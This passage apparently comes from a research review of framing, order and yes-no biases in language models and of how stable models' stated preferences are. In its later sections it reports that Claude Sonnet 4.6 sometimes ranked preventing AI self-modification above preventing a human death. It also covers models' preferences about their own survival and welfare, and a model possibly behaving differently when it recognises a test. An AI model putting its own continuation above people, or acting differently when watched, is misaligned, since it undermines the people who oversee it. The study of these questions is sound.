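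People favour the first or last item in many settings, so order effects are not unique to models. Consumer researchers have also described a "centre-stage effect", in which shoppers favour the product in the middle of a row. Yin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody has reported a preference for the middle in people. They write the same about the dependence on quality, but they tested no people themselves. Whether people share that dependence remains open until someone gives them the same colours and résumés.

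#### A way of breaking ties?

An indifferent chooser can always take the first option without harm. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether order can also override a real preference. They illustrate this with a model that values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it always picks the first option, so each option wins half the time when both orders are tested equally, and the model seems indifferent.

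Now suppose that temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option. Then a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, a preference that did not show at temperature 0. Yin and colleagues call such a preference "fragile". If the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0, they call the preference "robust".

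At temperature 0, the options' position determined the choice in all 12 combinations of model and colour level. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations showed a significant preference for one colour. One résumé was also chosen 1.5 times as often as the one it was compared with. Position can therefore lead a model to choose the option it otherwise picks less often.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favourably, as a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. It found that fitted values predict a model's other choices better when the fit averages over both orders. But averaging would improve the predictions whatever caused the effect, because it cancels any bias towards a position. The two accounts are also similar, since both predict that order matters most when the options are almost tied. In the example, the two values differ by 2%, and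 it makes little difference whether one calls this a fragile preference or near-indifference.

Order effects have become smaller in some newer models. *Utility Engineering* finds that they become rare as models grow, and Ge and colleagues found that order barely affected reasoning models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the verdict listed first had an average advantage of only 2.1 points, and 83% of model-question combinations produced the same verdict in all 33 runs. GPT-5-mini was an exception, leaning towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words but towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

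### Yes to both, or no to both

Someone who thinks you should leave a meeting to help a roommate ought to answer "yes" to "Do you leave?" and "no" to "Do you stay?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often answer "no" to both. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. They then tested new groups of people on rewritten dilemmas and on everyday conflicts from an online forum.

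404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the forum conflicts, the difference between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, shows that GPT-4o was an exception to the lean towards "no" described in that headline. Survey researchers have long known that some people lean towards "yes", because they tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

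Cheung and colleagues also found exaggerated omission bias in the models, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. When helping others required a change of course, both models and people chose to help about half the time. When helping only required carrying on as before, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99% of the time on average. In the classic moral dilemmas, people also show the bias, but less strongly than the models. *OMIT the Action* (2026) objects that the comparison rests on 13 paired stories and few families of models. Acting and not acting can also differ morally, so a preference for inaction is less clearly a mistake than answering "no" to both questions.

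#### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

A model that answers "no" twice may tend to reject proposals, favour the word "no", or favour whichever answer comes last. Earlier work had shown that the way answers are presented can easily mislead. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) ran the experiment with "Case 1" and "(A)" labels and concluded that previous findings about models' moral judgements did not hold. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) set out to distinguish the three explanations by testing ten models in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million requests and 20 dilemmas, many of them from Cheung and colleagues.

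The first step varies the question and the order of the answers. Each dilemma has one action that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Let p be the share of runs in which the model endorses that action when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("Do you approve?"), and let q be the share when "no" is the endorsing answer ("Do you oppose?"). The bias is p − q. A model that always endorses the action has p = q = 1 and no bias, while one that always answers "no" has p = 0, q = 1 and a bias of −1.

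Huang measures this bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the position effect and leaves the word effect unchanged, so half the sum of the two biases gives the word effect and half the difference gives the position effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias with "yes" first is −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. The model favours both the word "no" and the last option, so the two effects add when "no" is last. When "no" is first, they partly cancel, and the bias is −0.49.

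This step can't separate the word "yes" from the verdict it expresses. The second step therefore replaces the words with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varies the question, the meaning of the labels and the order independently. If the model still favours the affirmative answer both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?", it is drawn to affirming, whatever the label. Huang calls this verdict attachment. Three configurations without reasoning show how different the results can be:

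| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Almost all of the two Claude models' bias comes from favoring the word "no" and the option listed last, not from an inclination to reject proposals. Some of their answers could not be decoded, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain. GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased in the yes-or-no test but has the strongest attachment to the affirmative verdict of any model tested. In a yes-or-no question, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar pattern, with attachments of about 0.3.

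Huang's results therefore only partly support the claim that the yes-no bias comes from order and wording. That explanation fits the largest biases, but several of the newest models have a yes-no bias that remains however the options are ordered or labelled. Huang tested later models than Cheung and colleagues did. Huang didn't test people, so the results don't contradict the finding that people showed little yes-no bias on these dilemmas. The study used about a million requests, but each comparison included at most 18 dilemmas, which is a small sample of moral questions.

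As with order effects, the bias is largest when the model is close to evenly split between the answers and disappears when it strongly favors one. Reasoning reduces the bias unevenly. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70, but in Sonnet 4.6 it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, while its bias on the ordinary yes-or-no test hardly changed.

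### Human patterns and products of the format

If an inconsistency comes from the answer format, it should weaken or change direction when the format changes and the options stay the same. Most position effects and the large yes-no biases behave this way. GPT-5-mini's preferred position, for example, switches between formats. Huang let models state their decision in free text and had a second model classify it. 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action, and the answers agreed well with separate ratings of the same courses on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). The yes-or-no format had distorted the models' fairly stable views on these dilemmas.

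The effects of added options seem to depend more on the options themselves. Xie and colleagues also asked their models for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, and these too changed with the options on offer. The models also matched four separate human effects, so added options are the best case here for a human-like inconsistency. The hidden-zero effect is another candidate, though models differ from people in how they discount delay. WildFrame shows that people and models weigh new information in moderately similar ways, but doing so isn't an inconsistency in either.

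Verdict attachment fits neither description well. In Luna, it appeared with every set of labels and at every reasoning setting in Huang's full test, so it isn't a reaction to a particular word or position. It runs in the same direction as the human tendency to agree with survey statements, but people would have to answer the same crossed questions to show whether the two are alike in other ways.

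## Why would a model show a human-like framing effect?

Models could acquire a framing effect in several ways, and only some of them resemble what happens in people. A model may repeat the result of a published experiment from its training text. It may have learned the effect from patterns of choice in ordinary writing, or when its developers tuned it. It may also treat the wording as a clue about the options. Testing a model on a newly invented problem helps separate the first explanation from the others, because there is no published result to repeat.

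### What each explanation predicts

The disease problem appears in textbooks, papers and popular articles, so a model's training data probably includes what most people choose in it. The model may recall the answer to that one problem, or it may have learned the expected result of framing experiments and reproduce it whenever it recognises one, even with new content.

A model could also learn the pattern without being trained on any psychology texts. Writers may tend to recommend caution after describing lives that can still be saved, and a gamble after describing losses that are otherwise certain. A model trained to continue such texts would pick up the association.

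Later training could add a framing effect because the people who rate a model's answers are themselves influenced by framing. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists both the training text and the raters among the sources of models' biases.

Finally, people choose their words for reasons, so a reader may infer something from "200 people will be saved" that they wouldn't infer from "400 people will die." A model that uses such clues could have a good reason to switch its choice.

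| Explanation | Effect on a newly invented problem? | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of one published result | No | A new story removes it |
| Acting out a known kind of experiment | Only if the model recognises the experiment | Naming the experiment strengthens it |
| Pattern absorbed from ordinary writing | Yes, and before any tuning | Different training text |
| Habit added by later training | Yes, but only after tuning | Different tuning of the same pretrained model |
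| Reading the wording as information | Yes, if the wording leaves something open | More exact wording removes it |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, the third and fifth rows overlap, because a model could learn from ordinary writing what people usually mean by "saved".

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested recall by varying what gpt-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, could recognise. The instructions named the psychological experiment in half of the conditions and presented the same problem as a routine task in the other half. The problem was either the textbook disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure with the same structure but as little shared wording as possible.

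Bose also varied the model's persona. The instructions gave it no persona, described it as agreeable ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or described it as disagreeable ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others"). With about 160 answers per wording in each condition, the framing gaps in percentage points were:

| Scenario | Experiment named? | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
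|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Textbook | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Invented | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

With no persona and no mention of the experiment, the model took the safe option nearly every time under both gain and loss wording. When the instructions named the experiment, the model took the safe option in 99% of textbook-scenario runs under gain wording, but in only 38% under loss wording.

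If the model were recalling the published result, the effect should be larger in the textbook scenario. It was larger in the invented one, so Bose rules out recall of that specific result. The model may still be recalling the general pattern, that people are cautious when options are worded as gains and take risks when they are worded as losses, and reproducing it once the experiment is named. The name could also work as a plain hint, or the model could behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Bose suggests giving tasks the wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but has not yet run that experiment.

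The persona results fit the idea that the model acts out a pattern it knows. When the instructions named the experiment and described the model as disagreeable, it gambled more under gain wording than under loss wording, the reverse of the human effect. A disagreeable persona would more plausibly weaken an absorbed habit than reverse it, but a model that knows the expected answer and has been told to be contrary can give the opposite one. However, a smaller reversal also appeared in the invented scenario when nothing named the experiment, so knowing the name can't explain all of the reversal. Bose also cautions that the persona sentence may act as an instruction to disagree rather than as a personality.

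The near-zero gaps in the unnamed conditions are weaker evidence than they look. If a model takes the safe option almost 100% of the time under both wordings, a modest wording effect can't show up in the percentages. The disagreeable persona avoids this problem because it lowered safe choices to about half under both wordings. The gap was 4 points in the textbook scenario, with a margin of error of about 11, and −14 in the invented one. No hidden human-like effect emerged, but this isn't a neutral test because the persona reverses the effect elsewhere.

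Chandramouli and Gernand tested six other models, and all of them showed the effect without any mention of an experiment. Under each wording, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option almost exactly as often as gpt-oss-120B did in the textbook scenario when the instructions named the experiment. The dependence on a label may therefore be specific to gpt-oss-120B. But Chandramouli and Gernand kept the disease problem's main numbers, so a model could recognise the problem without being told.

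Bose tested framing on only this model, with one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. This matters most when comparing the two scenarios, whose framing gaps differ by 17 points. Paraphrasing alone could change the gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand measured by more than that, so the difference could be due to the particular text of each scenario. Nobody can confirm that the model's training text contained nothing like the invented scenario.

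Naming the experiment affected some biases more than others. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed a unanimous group into an obviously wrong answer until the instructions named the experiment. It then did so 83% of the time on the textbook task but only 39% of the time on an invented one, as we would expect if it were relying on recall. Anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned beforehand on a later estimate, hardly depended on whether the experiment was named. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and roughly repeated it when the question was about an invented quantity.

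### Where in training the effect arises

*Instructed to Bias*, a 2023 study, gave an early reason to suspect later training as a cause. It found that three biases were stronger in models after instruction tuning (tuning on example answers). These were the decoy effect (favoring an option more when a similar but worse one is added), preferring certain outcomes over more valuable uncertain ones, and judging arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. None of these is gain-loss framing, and comparing models before and after tuning doesn't show whether the examples created the biases or brought out ones already there.

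Three of the same researchers addressed that question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) by swapping the examples between two pretrained models. They tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two collections, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. A score of 1 means a complete shift in the human direction, and −1 a complete shift in the opposite direction.

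They then found that models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same tuning data. On a measure of how well a grouping separates the models, where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, grouping by tuning data 0.03 and a random grouping 0.01. Even the best of these separates the models only weakly, but the same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

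Their scores for framing alone are less clear:

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan | Developers' own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

In the middle two columns, the score depends heavily on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the tuning data. The last column doesn't fit this pattern. The developers of T5 also tuned it on Flan, and their version scored 0.44, four times as high as the reproduction and higher than the version of OLMo tuned by its own developers. Itzhak and colleagues used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and a tuning method that needs less computation, so more thorough tuning on the same kind of data may produce a framing effect that lighter tuning doesn't. Chance also affects the scores. The reproduction's three T5 models tuned on Flan, which differ only in their random seeds, scored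 −0.06, 0.09 and 0.29.

These questions asked for ratings on a scale, so they don't measure switching between a safe and a risky option. Even a decisive result in favour of pretraining would still leave two of the explanations possible, because the pretraining text contains both papers about the disease problem and other human writing.

More recently, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed Olmo 3 7B through every stage of training, using the versions its developers published after each stage. They asked 4,442 questions that call for an arbitrary pick, such as a random butterfly or a random number. They asked each one 30 times in its plain form, then once in each of 30 everyday situations.

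The tuned model named the monarch butterfly in all 30 plain runs and in 93% of the everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It picked the number 42 in 73% of plain runs but in only 13% of the situations, such as choosing a number for a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues call the first kind of bias deep and the second shallow. They measure depth by multiplying the two shares, which gives 0.93 for the butterfly and about 0.10 for the number.

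| Stage of training | Deep biases, share of questions | Shallow biases, share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After learning from example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep biases come from pretraining, and each later training stage adds more shallow ones. Vo and colleagues also found that the tuned model's favourite answer matched the pretrained model's on 62% of the questions with the deepest biases and 21% of those with the shallowest.

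Shallow biases grow in later training, and a framing effect might too, since it is also a dependence on wording. But a model that picks different numbers for a raffle ticket and a classroom exercise isn't inconsistent, because those are different situations. The same kind of experiment could settle whether gain-loss framing effects grow in later training, by giving the same published versions of Olmo 3 a gain-worded and a loss-worded version of an invented problem.

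Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model latent tendencies and that tuning affects how strongly they appear. This could reconcile the two studies, and it means tuning could either hide or expose a tendency. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites evidence of both. Intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, whereas other biases first appeared with instruction tuning. It also cites a comparison in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases. That agrees with the effect of mathematical training that Ge and colleagues reported, and suggests that any benefit these models get from later training is fairly specific.

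### Looking inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of bias in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations which of two kinds of prompt the model had read.

In the first attempt, one kind of prompt contained something that tends to cause a bias and the other added an instruction to think carefully. The classifiers were over 99% accurate even at the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to process the text. Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had merely detected the instruction, so they put advice into both kinds of prompt. For biases of judgement, the advice was either that mental shortcuts usually give reasonable answers or that they can lead to systematic errors.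 Accuracy was still 97.8% on average, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the models represent biases internally.

The new design doesn't fully remove the original problem, because the two pieces of advice still differ in content and wording. A classifier could succeed by detecting which advice the model had read, even if the advice didn't affect the model's answers. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about gain-loss framing, which Huang and colleagues pooled with 29 other biases.

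They then took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations while the models were answering. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. But subtracting a random direction worked nearly as well, with the learned directions having an advantage of only 1.6%, and a direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. The subtraction therefore seems more likely to have disturbed the models in a general way than to have removed a specific bias.

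The disturbance could lower the bias score by damaging the model. For biases of judgement, an answer counts as biased if it changes when the trigger is added, so a model too damaged to understand the question might give the same answer both times and count as unbiased. In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues eliminated bias completely only at strengths well above those at which the models failed all ten elementary questions, such as naming the capital of France. A weaker setting, which left Llama's results on 25 other tests almost unchanged, reduced bias by 5% to 9%.

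This leaves the origin of the framing effect mostly unsettled. A more direct experiment would record a model's activations on the gain and loss versions of one problem, copy the activations from one version into the model's run on the other at a chosen layer, and check whether its choice changes. That could show where in the computation the wording takes effect, but not how the model came to respond to it.

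### Reading the wording as information

Psychologists have long debated whether it is a mistake to respond to a frame. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other.

Their simplest example is a four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water. Speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was previously full than if it was previously empty. So a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has poured water out, even though "half full" describes the same level.

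How someone describes a thing can also reveal what they think of it. In a 1989 experiment, people acting as research supervisors gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. In 2006, Sher and McKenzie gave people background on either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Those with the impressive team were more likely to mention the successes. Hearing about the successes is therefore some evidence that the team is good, so it makes sense to give it a larger budget.

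This account works well for attribute framing, such as calling beef lean or fat. It is harder to apply to the disease problem, where the same wording describes both programmes. If "saved" signals approval, it signals approval of both the safe programme and the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how the shared wording could favour one of the two, so they do not rely on this account for risky choices.

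#### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

McKenzie and colleagues describe a more specific proposal that the psychologist David Mandel made in 2014. People may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", much as someone who tells a friend short of cash "I have $20" may have more.

This reading would make the two versions different problems. Suppose a reader takes "at least 200" to mean about 250 on average. The safe programme saves 250 people and the gamble still saves 200 on average, so the safe programme is better. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean about 450, the safe programme leaves 150 survivors, and the gamble is better. A reader who cares only about the average number of survivors would switch programmes without being inconsistent, and the curves in prospect theory wouldn't be needed to explain the switch.

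The proposal explains why completing the description of the safe option often removes the framing effect. If 600 people are at risk, and at least 200 are saved and at least 400 are not, then exactly 200 are saved and exactly 400 are not. But DeKay still found a framing effect with complete descriptions, where the numbers must be exact, which is evidence against the proposal as a complete explanation.

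McKenzie and colleagues add that it is implausible that people read sums of money as minimums. One of their examples is the 1979 problem about bonuses of $1,000 and $2,000, where hardly anyone would take a sure $500 to mean $500 or more. The objection also applies to models, because three of the models Bini and colleagues tested always switched their choice on that problem, though they may have recognised it.

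#### Testing the account on models

A model could well have learned to treat wording as information. Writers who say "half empty" often go on to describe something running out, and knowing this helps a model predict the rest of a document. A model that has learned many such patterns from ordinary writing would show a framing effect because it uses the information in the wording.

Researchers could test whether a model reads the numbers as minimums by writing "exactly 200 people will be saved" and "exactly 400 people will die". If the gap disappears, the model was probably reading them that way. Bose's design doesn't include this test. In Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak text, 400 people will die "for certain", which rules out chance but still allows more than 400 deaths.

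In a second test, researchers would tell the model that a coin toss decided between the two wordings. The model should then ignore the wording if it had been treating it as a clue about the writer, but would have no reason to change its answers if it merely associates "die" with gambling. In a third test, they would tell the model that one programme is much better than expected and another much worse, and ask it to describe both to an official. If it prefers "saved" for the good programme, it has at least learned the link between wording and quality that the information account requires.

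### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Recall of one famous result is the easiest explanation to rule out as the whole cause. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was at least as strong on an invented scenario as on the textbook one, and the models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested also changed their choices with the wording on topics other than disease. Recall may still contribute, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were most sensitive to wording on the outbreak problem.

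The best explanation for gpt-oss-120B's behaviour is that it was acting out a known kind of experiment, because the human-like effect appeared only when the instructions named the experiment. This explanation is much less certain for models that show the effect without being told about the experiment. They may recognise the structure of the disease problem and act out the experiment unprompted, or they may have learned the pattern in some other way. Testing them on an invented problem with unfamiliar numbers and a different layout would help to distinguish these possibilities, particularly if the experimenter also asked each model, in a separate request, what the problem reminded it of.

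The evidence on training suggests that a model's general profile of biases comes from pretraining, but the results for framing are too unstable to rule out a large contribution from tuning. The evidence also doesn't show whether models learn the effect from published framing experiments or from ordinary writing. Testing this would require training a model on text without descriptions of framing experiments and checking whether the effect still appears, which would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

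The two explanations hardest to tell apart are that the model absorbed a human habit and that it treats the wording as information, since both predict a framing effect on a new problem that nobody has named. Complete descriptions alone won't separate them, because adding a second number and the opposite word ("not saved") could also weaken a habit tied to the original wording. Adding "exactly" is a better test because it keeps the emotional words and changes only what the numbers can mean. It takes at most a few hundred requests.

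## Do models' preferences about their own tasks and about the world depend on framing?

When researchers ask a language model which gamble to take or which programme to fund, its answer may not express its own preferences. The model may be solving what looks like a textbook problem, or giving the advice users expect. Ford and colleagues' flight and hotel questions, for example, were explicitly about someone else's money. If such answers change with the wording, the wording may have changed only how the model interpreted the question.

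In other experiments, a model chooses between two tasks or says which of two states of the world it would prefer. Its broad ranking stays fairly stable when the question is reworded or the setting changes. The order of similar options changes more, as does the measured strength of its preferences. Most of these experiments change the surrounding task or who is asking, but keep the descriptions of the options the same. They therefore test something broader than a framing effect, and a changed answer isn't always an inconsistency.

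### One ranking fitted to thousands of choices

The main claim that models have stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The pairs came from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a kind of random-utility model in which the value of each outcome varies a little from one choice to the next. The probability that the model picks the first outcome is

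Φ((a − b) / s)

where a and b are the average utilities of the two outcomes, s is their combined spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If s is 1, an outcome that leads by 1 wins 84% of the time, and one that leads by 0.1 wins 54% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility model fits the choices of more capable AI systems better, and that systems from different developers end up with similar utilities. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a system would trade for one life in another. The fitted utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, altered the phrasing, capitalisation and labels, or put unrelated text in front. The utilities also stayed stable when the questions came at various points in long records of coding work, but giving the system a different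 persona changed them.

Of these changes, only the persona gives a model a reason to answer differently. In ordinary use, though, a model often makes this kind of choice as part of a task, such as drafting an article for someone.

### The same question inside an article or a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices depend on the writing task they are given. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They put a line before each question telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and a line after it telling the model to reason within that context before answering A or B. In a fifth, neutral version, they gave the model only the question. The options had the same wording in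 all five versions.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether two contexts produced different choices, and the difference was statistically significant in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of comparisons between contexts were also significant, compared with 10% between paraphrases and 5% between temperatures, the last of which is about what chance alone would produce.

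Some of this sensitivity can't be a change in preference, because it also affected answers about life expectancy, which is the same in either context. On the four traits that were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, 40% of comparisons were significant. On the other two, how democratic a country is and how long its people live, 31% were. But the shifts were larger on matters of taste. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" and poorer "Global South" countries moved by 1.9 places between contexts on those traits, and by 0.4 places on the other two. Relative to its own average, every model leaned towards southern countries in the vlog version and towards northern ones in the neutral version.

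The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. Across the whole list, the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. Within a single domain, they agreed less:

| Domain | Average correlation between contexts | Lowest for any model and pair of contexts | Significant changes of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.42 | 24% |
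| Animals | 0.92 | 0.70 | 34% |
| The AI's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Power for AI systems | 0.96 | 0.77 | 19% |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.89 | 7% |

The averages are high in every domain, although Trhlik and colleagues emphasise the low values in the third column. In the least stable domain, human life, the outcomes are preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven regions. A model that valued lives nearly equally would have many near-ties among these outcomes, and a small effect of context could reorder them. Low correlations also arise easily in a short list. With four outcomes, for example, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

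Some changes in rank still matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. Anyone checking whether a model puts itself before people would get different answers depending on the context.

#### What the 2.47 measures

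Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates between outcomes in all five contexts by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest on average across the models, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of about 1.9.

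These figures compare the two most extreme of five contexts. Between two contexts picked at random, the median pair's rate differed by a factor of about 1.55. Chance also contributes to these differences. Five repeats of the neutral version would give slightly different rates, so the largest divided by the smallest would be above 1.

A ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 in two contexts, while outcome B has 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other. The exchange rate goes from about 7 to 20, a factor of 3, although B's utility changed by only 0.2. This probably explains much of the extreme end of the results, where one pair in ten had a factor above about 22. It is less likely to explain the rates between money and lives, since the utilities of a million dollars and a saved life should both be well above zero.

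#### Whose preference changes?

Exchange rates that nearly double between contexts are unlikely to be fixed properties of a model. The finding that coherence rises with capability can still be right, because a model could follow one consistent ranking when it writes an essay and another when it writes a Reddit post. In both experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Sensitivity may also grow with capability, but five models are too few to establish that.

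It is harder to say whether the model's own preferences change. Trhlik and colleagues chose these contexts because, unlike a persona, they don't tell the model to be someone else. But a vlog script is written in the first person for the user to read out, so the model has to choose what that user would say. A speechwriter who praises different things for a farmers' union and a bank hasn't changed their own values. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a shift in preferences from a shift in what the model infers the user expects. An experimenter could try to separate the two by asking the model, within each context, which option suits the article and which it prefers itself.

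### Who is asking

Anthropic describes a test of a related influence in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the tests it ran on the model. Mythos Preview had suggested several changes to its own situation, such as having a say in its training. Anthropic then asked whether it would prefer one of these "welfare interventions" or being helpful in a minor way, such as saving a user several hours of work.

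The question came in several versions. One simply asked which situation the model would prefer. Another began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A third added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The models chose the intervention this often:

| Model | Neutral question | From the welfare team | With the note on training |
|---|---|---|---|
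| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

One sentence in the card reverses the last two figures for Mythos Preview, but the order here matches the rest of the card and the other two models.

Rewording the question within one version had much less effect. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different phrasings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer 8% of the time, whereas mentioning the welfare team changed at least 24% of its answers. The three models stayed in the same order in every version, so the finding that Mythos Preview chooses these interventions more often than Sonnet 4.6 does is more reliable than the finding that it chooses them 83% of the time.

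These shifts could be rational. An employee might mention an uncomfortable chair to the office manager but not to a stranger, because the manager has a reason to ask and can do something about it. The note on training also gives the model an argument for changing its answer. But the shifts could also come from a habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear, and the percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

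Mythos Preview's choices also depended on the alternative. It chose the intervention only 12% of the time when doing so meant that a minor harm would occur, such as a user receiving an insult. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, the later Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put helpfulness before its own circumstances. Even when it chose an intervention, it cited the benefit to the user 73% of the time.

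### Choosing a task and then doing it

The choices so far are all stated choices, since they had no consequences. In an enacted choice, the model has to carry out the option it picks. Anthropic used enacted choices to rank 3,600 tasks. It showed Mythos Preview two tasks at a time, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a task with a 400-point lead over another is expected to be chosen ten times as often when the two are paired.

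Anthropic then changed the instructions. One version was a casual paraphrase in which the model didn't have to do the task. Another described a shared queue from which other AI agents would take the remaining tasks. Three more asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Without the "most helpful" version, correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. The "most helpful" ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's preferred tasks. This isn't inconsistent, because asking which task is most helpful is different from asking which one the model prefers. A person can likewise find their tax return more useful than gardening and still prefer to garden.

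The answer format can also affect the preferences models express. In a small experiment posted on a forum and based on an earlier Anthropic study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among 12 tasks, answering either in free text or in a fixed format that ruled out refusals. Each model preferred the same tasks to doing nothing in both formats, but the strength of its preferences often differed. One reason is that the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely. The models didn't have to do the tasks they chose.

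#### Twenty models at work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave enacted choices to 20 models from ten developers. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words or writing Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke meanings for acronyms.

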